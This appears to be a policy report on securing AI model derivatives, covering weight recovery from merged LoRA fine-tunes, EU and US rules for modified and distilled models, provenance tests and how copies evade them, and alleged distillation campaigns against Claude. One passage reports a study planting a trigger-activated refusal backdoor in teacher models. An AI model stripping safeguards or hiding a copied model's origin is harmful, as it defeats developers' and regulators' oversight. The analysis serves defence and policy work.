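Horwitz and colleagues showed that a set of derivatives can reveal the weights of the model they came from. They assumed that an attacker has the full weights of several LoRA fine-tunes of one base model, with each adapter already merged in, but has never seen the base model. Each copy's weights are the base weights plus a different low-rank correction. The attacker can't separate the two from a single copy, but can recover the base weights from several.

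They tested an image classifier (ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5), and Mistral-7B at two stages of post-training. The errors below are the square roots of their reported mean squared errors and aren't comparable between rows.

| Model | Copies used | Typical error if one fine-tune stands in for the original | Typical error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
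| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Errors this small are well below the normal rounding error of 16-bit storage, so the recovery was exact for practical purposes. The recovered Mistral model also gave answers very similar to the original's. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so the method also works on copies made outside a laboratory.

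The attack works only on low-rank fine-tunes, and Horwitz and colleagues expected full fine-tuning to be the hardest case. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA. But they also knew of no defence against the attack, and a developer can't recall copies it has already published.

For a security mandate, the extra harm from recovering the base model is probably modest, because anyone holding eight complete fine-tunes already has nearly all of its ability. They gain a version from before the fine-tuning, perhaps without safety training, but CNAS's estimate suggests that safeguards can be removed by other means for a few hundred dollars. Recovery matters more to a developer that sells deliberately limited copies and relies on the base staying secret. Such a developer should assess the risk of several customers' copies leaking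 together, since some customers may store them much less carefully than others.

Bin Adil and Aamir have since applied related algebra to merges. For a published merge of three models, they estimated the parents' shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where the true shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their tool needs a list of candidate parents and doesn't reconstruct a missing one. But because a merge is close to a weighted sum, someone who knew the recipe and had every parent except one could in principle estimate the last. A developer that publishes a merge containing one of its secret models could therefore expose that model.

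### When a modified model becomes a new one

If a company changes another company's model enough, it makes sense to hold the company that made the changes responsible for the result. Legislators can set the threshold at a fixed amount of compute, as SB 1047 did at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or at a share of the original model's compute. They can also go by lineage alone, so that a descendant stays a derivative however much anyone changes it.

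The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is only an indicator of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which is the underlying test. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 and expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

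The Commission's draft instead set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission argues for a share of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large models more strictly. For ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model, using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much data as the original developer used.

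The European Commission applies a different rule to the original provider, treating the large pretraining run and everything the provider or its contractors later make from it as one model. Its guidelines cite quantisation and merging as reasons to read "model" broadly. A provider must therefore secure its own 4-bit copies and fine-tunes as part of the model, however little they cost to make. This avoids the gap in SB 1047's wording on cheap fine-tunes.

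Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and another company fine-tunes a copy with 4 × 10²⁵. At $2 per GPU-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $56 million.

| Rule | Threshold for this model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line of 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | New model; the second company takes over |
| One third of original compute | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Same model; the first company stays responsible |
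| Pure lineage | None | Derivative of the first model, however much training follows |

The result under the share rule could change if the second company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is one twentieth of the normal threshold here, and the second company would become the provider. This gives developers an odd incentive to keep their training compute secret, because doing so can shift responsibility to their customers.

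The share rule also allows very large modifications to the largest models. If the original took 10²⁷ operations to train, another company could spend 3 × 10²⁶ on modifying it without reaching a third of the original compute. That is three times the compute at which SB 53 starts to cover a new model. The Commission could still find a significant change in capabilities, but the company couldn't tell that from the amount of compute it used.

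Small changes can also add up. Zhu and colleagues describe Llemma, a mathematics model built on Code Llama, which was already a fine-tune of Llama 2. Llemma had received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's training. If different companies carry out the steps in such a chain and each step stays below a third, none of them becomes the provider of a new model, even though the total is above a third. The guidelines could fix this by counting all the compute used since the last model that someone took responsibility for.

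Compute rules don't capture merging and pruning, which can change a model with almost no training. A company that merges fine-tunes of two models from different developers uses no training compute, so it is not a new provider under the one-third criterion. A rule based purely on lineage would at least classify the merged model as a descendant of both.

All three rules give the same result for most fine-tunes. A $200,000 job on the same model would use about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.07% of the original compute, and would not produce a new model under any of the rules. For these copies, the mandate's most important feature is that it protects derivatives at all. Pure lineage does this best for a developer's own files because it requires no calculation. It would need exemptions for copies too reduced to be useful and for descendants of published models that add nothing dangerous. It is worse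 for assigning responsibility between companies, since the first developer would be responsible forever for changes it never saw.

### Who protects a copy that someone else holds

Suppose a drug company commissions that $200,000 fine-tune and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. The original developer, the drug company or the cloud provider could be responsible for guarding it. SB 1047 would have left the duty with the original developer, provided the developer "controlled" the copy.

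Under the Commission's guidelines, the answer depends partly on how the fine-tuning happened. If the drug company sent its data through an API and the developer kept the weights, the developer has probably made the modification itself, because the guidelines call control of the weights an important factor. The copy is then part of the developer's model. If the drug company received the weights and tuned them on its own servers, it is the modifier, but its fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, so it isn't a provider. A company also doesn't become a provider just by hosting a model that someone else uploaded.

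The original developer is then the only company with a security duty under this part of the AI Act, but it can't secure someone else's data centre itself. It can write security terms into the contract and refuse to hand over the weights if the customer won't accept them, but the guidelines don't require it to do either.

Ball's draft statute, by contrast, treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the resulting model. This suits the draft's main subjects, transparency and liability, because the company that chose the fine-tuning objectives can best explain how the model behaves.

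It works less well against theft. The draft requires a safety and security framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months. A drug company that spends less counts as the developer of its fine-tune but doesn't have to describe how it protects the file. The original developer spends enough to be covered, but could argue that the fine-tune isn't its model. Neither company might then be responsible for protecting what the fine-tune inherited from the base model, which is the most valuable part of the copy.

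Other parts of the draft narrow that gap. A framework must describe measures to secure "unreleased model weights and sensitive artifacts", and the clause isn't limited to models the company developed, so a large developer that hosts a customer's fine-tune should probably cover it in its framework. "Sensitive artifacts" could also include adapters, though the draft doesn't define the term. Frameworks must also address vendor risk, which could include a cloud provider's security. None of these provisions protects the weights when the customer holds them itself.

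A better rule against theft would require anyone who holds a complete copy to protect it, and bar developers from giving unpublished weights to anyone who can't. The cloud provider and the drug company would then both have to protect their copies. Few hospitals or drug companies could defend weights against a foreign intelligence service, so most would have to use hosted models instead. That is a real drawback for customers who don't want their data to leave their premises. For the most capable models, the restriction is probably justified, since the weights would otherwise be only as safe as the least secure customer's copy. The fine-tuner could still be responsible for the model's behaviour, as Ball proposes.

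### Proving where a model came from

A developer's records should show where each file came from, so an inspector will rarely need a scientific test. Tests matter when a suspected copy turns up elsewhere and its owner denies copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation of 0.927 on one measure of the weights. Unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

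The strongest evidence that such disputes can be settled comes from Zhu and colleagues. Their main test works because the units inside a model's layers have no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units end up in different positions in separately trained models, but a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order. The test matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matches fall in the same positions. Because the order is random in unrelated models, the test can calculate the exact probability of seeing that much agreement by chance.

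They applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. It detected Llemma's relationship to other models despite Llemma's 750 billion extra tokens of training. It also correctly found no relationship between two models that had the same design and data but different random starting points.

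Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by rearranging the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand that. It also separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and still worked after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first test, however, it doesn't give mathematically guaranteed probabilities.

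There is less evidence that simpler tools are reliable. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. It identified the correct parent for 13 of 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons. Even if those comparisons were independent, that result would be consistent with a true false-match rate of almost 3%. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so scanning all of them with a false-match rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,900 false matches. The tool found no match for one model whose makers had added layers, and gave an inconclusive result for a copy in a particular 4-bit format.

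Ordinary compression does little to hide a copy's origin from other tests. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored altered copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on a scale where 1 indicates clear descent. Quantised copies averaged 0.999, copies with an adapter added in 0.998, and lightly fine-tuned copies 0.980. Pruned copies averaged 0.937, and the lowest scored 0.855. The samples were small, with three to nine copies of each kind.

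Heavy retraining on different material may do more to hide a model's origin. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints partly reflect a model's training data, so retraining on a very different subject can make them unreliable. Zhu and colleagues' result for Llemma suggests that some methods avoid this problem. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch an adversary who has the resources to retrain a model on a large scale, and they cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

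Tests can also mistake independently trained models for copies. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined REEF, which compares how two models represent the same text internally and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Every unrelated pair they tried scored above 0.5. This was partly due to a statistical bias that could give two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. Correcting the bias reduced that score to 0.001, but unrelated models still averaged 0.646, compared with 0.801 for related ones. One small model in Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher against a separately trained model than against its own fine-tuned version. Models trained on similar text seem to develop similar representations, regardless of who made them.

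All the tests above need the suspect model's weights, which a thief who only offers an API won't provide. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works without them. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier on. If a suspect model tends to remember the developer's training examples better the later they came in the developer's own random order, it almost certainly came from that training run. Across more than 40 fine-tunes, the probability of a chance match was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six.

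To use this method, the developer must have kept a data manifest, a record of the order in which the model saw its data, and must show at least a sample of it to whoever checks the result. Developers therefore have a reason to preserve the manifest after training ends, and regulators have a reason to protect it as carefully as the weights.

Even a perfect test result proves only that two models share an ancestor. If two companies each fine-tune the same open-weight model, their models will test as related although neither company has stolen anything. A mandate should therefore define derivatives by how they were made, and treat test results as evidence in a dispute. For example, it could require anyone whose model strongly matches an unpublished one to produce their training records. The weight-based tests can't identify distilled models. Zhu and colleagues count a student model and its teacher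 as independent even if the student learned everything from the teacher's answers.

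## Distilled models and model outputs

A distilled model can have much of a larger model's ability but none of its weights, so a definition of derivatives that depends on copying weights does not cover it. Its training data is also hard to protect, because it comes from the larger model's answers, which the developer sells.

### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model reads a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of whether hidden behaviours pass from teacher to student, trained some of its students this way. For one token, the loss (the number that training reduces) has this form:

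L = (1 − w) × [−log q(y)] + w × Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

Here y is the actual next token, q(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, and p(v) is the teacher's. The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the student gives y a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a sum over the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight w balances the two terms, and the study used 0.5.

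Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7%, Melbourne 2% and everything else 1%. A half-trained student gives them 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. With natural logarithms, and counting "everything else" as one token, the first term is 0.51 and the second is 0.23, so the loss is 0.37. From the text alone, the student would have learned only that Canberra is right, but from the teacher's probabilities it also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, and by how much. Developers often use a setting called temperature to flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

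An outsider who sees only the teacher's text can still train a model on it using the first term alone. The text is more useful if it includes a reasoning trace, the steps the teacher wrote before its answer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that people now also use "distillation" for a third method, in which the stronger model judges the weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning.

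None of these methods copies a weight from the teacher. The student often starts as somebody else's open-weight model, so a lineage test would trace it to that model instead. It also fits none of the four kinds of derivative in California's SB 1047. The exception is a student made by pruning the teacher and then training what is left on the teacher's outputs. The pruning makes that student a derivative, even if it behaves exactly like one built from scratch.

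### How much ability transfers

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026) found that what a student model inherits from its teacher depends on the kind of ability. Students picked up some of a teacher's benchmark-related behaviour even when their training text was only number sequences generated by the teacher. The experimenters also planted a backdoor in some teachers that made them refuse to answer whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained to match the teacher's probabilities could inherit much more.

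If that pattern holds for larger models, withholding probabilities won't be enough to stop general ability from passing to student models. The result is also consistent with the common worry that student models lose their teachers' safeguards, since a safeguard is another behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. But the study tested planted refusals, and ordinary safety training may transfer differently.

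Much of the benefit of distillation seems to come from reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a defence in which the developer rewrites the traces before anyone sees them. Student models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights did worse after training on the rewritten traces than on the originals. Telling the teacher model to write unhelpful traces had little effect, leaving the students' accuracy within 3% of the normal result.

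The best-known direct comparison of a student model with its teacher comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in its January 2025 report on its R1 model. DeepSeek used R1, which has 671 billion weights, to help produce about 800,000 training examples, and fine-tuned several open-weight models on them. A student with 32 billion weights, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition on its first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, that model solved only 47%.

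A student about one twentieth the size of its teacher achieved most of its teacher's performance on this test. This was a favourable case, because the Qwen model was already good at mathematics. The 2026 studies used small teachers, so they don't show whether the same would happen with today's frontier models. For example, the teacher has 14 billion weights in *DistillGuard* (2026) and 12 billion in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026).

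### A developer's own student

When a developer distills its own model, the student can be almost as dangerous as the teacher in some field and still use far too little compute to be a covered model.

If the developer of the 8-billion-weight student from the start of this report trains it on 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's answers, the training takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Laws like SB 53 add the compute for later modifications to an existing model, but the student isn't a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's compute isn't added to the student's. SB 53's definition of "model weights" excludes the parameters of any model below the threshold, including the student's.

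The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) tried to cover distilled models by defining a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The developer's security protocol had to describe protections for all the frontier models it controlled, including distilled models that met this definition.

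The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition therefore depended on both a model's origin and its capabilities. It left out a student model the same size as its teacher, and probably one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge. It also left out a model distilled from another student, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10²⁶ test.

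The $5 million minimum left a bigger gap. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour, as before, and that each student has capabilities similar to its teacher's. The first row resembles DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, with a guess of 5,000 tokens per example and one pass through the set.

| Student | Operations | Cost | Covered by the 2025 bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 | No |
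| 8 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens of stored answers | 9.6 × 10²² | $133,000 | No |
| The same student, matching a trillion-weight teacher that runs during training | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | $5.7 million | Arguably |
| 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens of stored answers | 6 × 10²⁴ | $8.3 million | Yes |

The second and third rows describe students of the same size, which might be equally capable. The bill counted compute "used in the final training run", which arguably includes the compute used to run a teacher that supplies its probabilities as the student trains. If the developer generated the teacher's answers beforehand, that compute would probably not count. A developer could therefore have kept a student outside the law by running the teacher before training instead of during it.

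The clause didn't cover most outsiders, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have had no duties.

The amendments to New York's bill removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the compute test and, like California's law, calls for developers to secure "unreleased model weights". Most of the changes brought New York into line with California, so legislators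 probably removed the clause for consistency rather than because they had found a fault in it.

Capability is a better filter than cost for deciding which of a frontier developer's own student models need special protection. Whatever a student cost, it needs that protection if it has kept its teacher's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, but not if it can only sort customer emails. A minimum cost makes as little sense for these models as it did for the developer's cheap fine-tunes under SB 1047.

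### Outsiders who train on a service's answers

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) is the most detailed public allegation that companies have distilled a competitor's model through its own service. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

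| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account. MiniMax made nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%. Anthropic reports that it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

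If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the 16 million answers would hold 32 billion tokens, or about 130 GB of text. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $480,000. That is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, though a distiller also has to pay for its own training.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House China committee earlier in 2026. It said that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's answers to create an imitation without its guardrails, and that the activity continued after OpenAI took countermeasures, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Google has published similar findings.

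DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's figures, though an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used distillation as a priority issue to unite its own agencies and legislators. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it hasn't published those records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the same kind of accusation in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by six Chinese companies, according to Aishwarya Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

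Companies outside China also distill competitors' models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Anthropic claims that the three companies' advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. This is plausible because developers with much less to spend on compute have a strong reason to learn from their rivals' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that Chinese research papers document a deliberate effort to distil step-by-step reasoning,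 which the report considers the most expensive ability to build.

Several specialists think the effect is smaller than Anthropic suggests. Kyle Chan told the House China committee in April that the campaigns were serious but could improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that Moonshot's Kimi model owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited the three accused companies, objects to blaming the whole country for what three of its many laboratories are accused of doing.

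DeepSeek is the hardest case for Anthropic's argument. Sokhansanj points out that it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude but makes some of China's strongest models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the other two companies had used Claude much more broadly.

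But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek's R1 experiment needed only 800,000 examples to turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are about four times that number, and MiniMax's 13 million about 16 times. Even 150,000 well-chosen answers might save a company months at the start of a project. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to start training a model to reason, but thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On that view, cutting off access would delay these companies but not stop them.

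The White House has said that models distilled in this way don't match the original's full performance, even if they look comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Both could be right, because a student model that learns from several teachers and then gets further training can overtake one of them in a particular field. Overtaking a teacher is little evidence of how much the student learned from its teachers, though.

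To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models. A government laboratory could run a smaller version of the test, and Sokhansanj suggests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do so. Until someone does, the evidence suggests that the answers gave the companies a head start of unknown size, larger for MiniMax and Moonshot than for DeepSeek.

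### Contract, computer misuse and trade secrets

Developers have few good legal claims against someone who trains on their models' answers. Copyright doesn't help, because American law requires a human author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court let stand an appeals court ruling upholding that requirement.

Contract is the most direct remedy. The major providers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to train competing systems, so a customer who does so is in breach. But the terms bind only the customer. Tiwari points out that a company that buys collected outputs from a data broker may not have breached any contract. Even against a direct customer, a developer would have to prove what happened inside a rival's training cluster, possibly in another country.

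The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but a distiller with a paid account and a valid key has authorisation. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), liability depends on whether someone may enter a part of a system, not on why they want the information. Sokhansanj thinks the Act still has some force against people who return under false identities after a provider has cut them off. He cites an appeals court decision upholding the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials to take records from a public website. On this theory the offence would be using the false account, so the Act would not cover a distiller who never needed one.

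Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but an AI developer shows its model's answers to anyone who pays. The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which involved a company that let the public look up life-insurance quotes. A hacker hired by a competitor used a bot to collect 43 million of them. The appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though every quote was public, and that collecting so many by bot could be improper.

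Tiwari thinks that reasoning gives AI developers an argument, but a narrow one, because a paying customer has express permission to ask questions and Compulife's competitor had also copied code. She wants Congress to extend the rule to systematic extraction through authorised accounts. Sokhansanj thinks *Compulife* marks the outer limit of the law and that the limit should not move. In his view, a new right over answers would let companies that trained their models on everyone else's writing stop others from training on those models' answers. The two largely agree on current law but disagree on whether an AI company should have something like ownership of text it has already sold.

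### The bills and the White House memorandum

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill would punish foreign distillers but would not require developers to secure anything.

The bill's central term is "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authority in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also meet one of three conditions:

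1. The querying gets around technical, contractual or geographic access controls.
2. The person uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. The querying breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's answers for such purposes.

A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps technical information such as the weights private, sets the terms of use, and generally offers access only through its own interface. The owner must be a US person, but the bill sets no compute threshold, so an American company's small closed model would get the same protection as a frontier model. Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, or the timing of a rival model's development.

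The bill would require the Secretary of State to assess, within 180 days of enactment, who has carried out extraction attacks. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers, an interagency committee would decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the President could freeze their American assets. One of the bill's opening findings describes distillers as acquiring weights and architectures through these attacks. This blurs the useful distinction between a model's outputs and the model itself, because querying a model normally gives a distiller neither its weights nor its architecture.

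The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), so some of the original wording may have changed. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill with a similar aim, went to the Banking Committee in August. Neither bill had reached a floor vote when Tiwari wrote in November, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Both also cover only foreign actors, so neither would apply if an American company distilled another American company's model.

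The White House memorandum came out on 23 April, the day after the committee vote. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum says the government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. It promises to share information with American companies, help them develop good defensive practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for more specific accountability measures and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

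The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, takes a slower approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to start talking to industry within 180 days, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards. If Congress passed both this bill and H.R. 8283, the country could end up with two definitions of a distillation attack, one for sanctions and one for defence.

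### Who else a broad rule would catch

Under the third condition in H.R. 8283, what counts as an attack depends on each company's terms of service. Suppose a startup in Toronto pays for an American model, collects 5,000 answers under its own name, and uses them to train a small customer-service model. If the provider's terms prohibit that, the startup has carried out a model extraction attack under the bill as introduced. It also becomes an "entity of concern", a term that includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. The government might well decide not to sanction the startup, but the bill would have the State Department put it on the public list.

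Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that terms of service are private contracts that change often and sometimes forbid harmless conduct. She would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicitly protect academic research, open-source work and security testing. The bill exempts training that follows the provider's terms, but this protects researchers only as long as the provider permits their work.

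A broad rule could also interfere with research on distillation. The experiments on hidden behaviours and rewritten traces all trained student models on another model's answers. They used open-weight models, which H.R. 8283 does not cover, but a foreign university that repeated them on a closed model might need the model owner's permission. That could make it harder to resolve the dispute over how much distillation contributes.

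Sanctions would have side effects too. Just Security, which favours strong action, warns that freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models.

A security mandate is less likely to affect outsiders, since its duties apply to the developer, but it could still burden ordinary model compression. If every student model counted as a protected asset, a developer might need frontier-grade security for a tiny model that completes sentences on a phone, and it couldn't provide that security after shipping the phone.

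### What a mandate could protect

A mandate can't usefully keep the answers themselves secret, but it can protect some things around them.

Token probabilities are the easiest output to restrict. A provider can stop returning them, or return them only to customers it has checked. This would inconvenience customers who use them to judge how confident a model is. The October study suggests that withholding them would do more to limit the copying of rare behaviours than of general ability. Sokhansanj knew of no evidence that distillers were obtaining full probability distributions. Other features of an interface also matter. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes a service that only answers questions from one that also lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. A mandate could require developers to record what each interface returns and who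 can use it, which an inspector could check in a day.

Hidden reasoning deserves stronger protection. Many providers show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A mandate can require developers to guard the original traces in their logs, where an intruder could copy them in bulk. It shouldn't require models to refuse requests to explain their answers, because students and programmers have good reasons to ask.

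Stored output sets are the most neglected of these assets. A developer that distils its own model first builds a collection of the teacher's best answers, often with full reasoning. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would take up about 16 GB, the same as the 8-billion-weight student. A thief could copy them just as quickly and use them to train any model, including a much larger one. They would also be better than anything an outsider could collect through an account, because the developer has already removed the mistakes. Laws that protect only weights do not cover them. A mandate could give them the same protection as the most capable model the developer has trained on them.

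For ordinary answers, the only practical duty concerns access to the model. A mandate could require developers to verify large customers, look for bulk collection of answers, close the accounts responsible and tell the government. California's and New York's theft provisions don't require a developer to report a campaign like the ones Anthropic described, because nobody accessed the weights. Developers also need to warn each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they exchange.

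The standard for preventing distillation has to be reasonable effort, because some distillation will look like heavy ordinary use. A developer required to prevent all of it could comply only by closing its service to the public. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article supporting H.R. 8283, links to a New York Times interview in which a researcher calls distillation "basically impossible to stop".

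## Training code, data recipes and algorithmic insights

Weights and stored outputs are files, so a developer can find and guard them. Much of the knowledge needed to make a model is also in files, but some of it exists only in researchers' heads.

### The assets behind the weights

Training code splits a run across thousands of chips, manages their memory and restarts the job when one fails. Good code saves money without changing the model. The earlier estimate of $139 million for 10²⁶ operations is based on chips doing useful work at 40% of their rated speed. With code that reached only 30%, the same run would cost $185 million, or $46 million more.

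The configuration, which holds a run's settings, is a small text file, but finding good values can take hundreds of trial runs.

A data recipe specifies the sources, filters and proportions to use, how often to repeat each source, and when in the training run the model should see it. A rival with the recipe can apply it to its own copy of the public web. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026) listed training data sets and algorithmic secrets among the things Chinese companies could obtain through hacking or insiders.

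Reinforcement learning needs environments, each of which combines a task, the tools for attempting it and a program that grades the result. An environment might contain broken software, a simulated computer and tests that the repaired software has to pass. Developers buy some environments from outside suppliers, who may keep copies.

Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 ideas at $200,000 each and finds that five of them help. A rival planning to test the same ideas would save $9 million of the $10 million if it obtained the list of 45 failures, even if it learned nothing about the successes.

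### One recipe as code, document and memory

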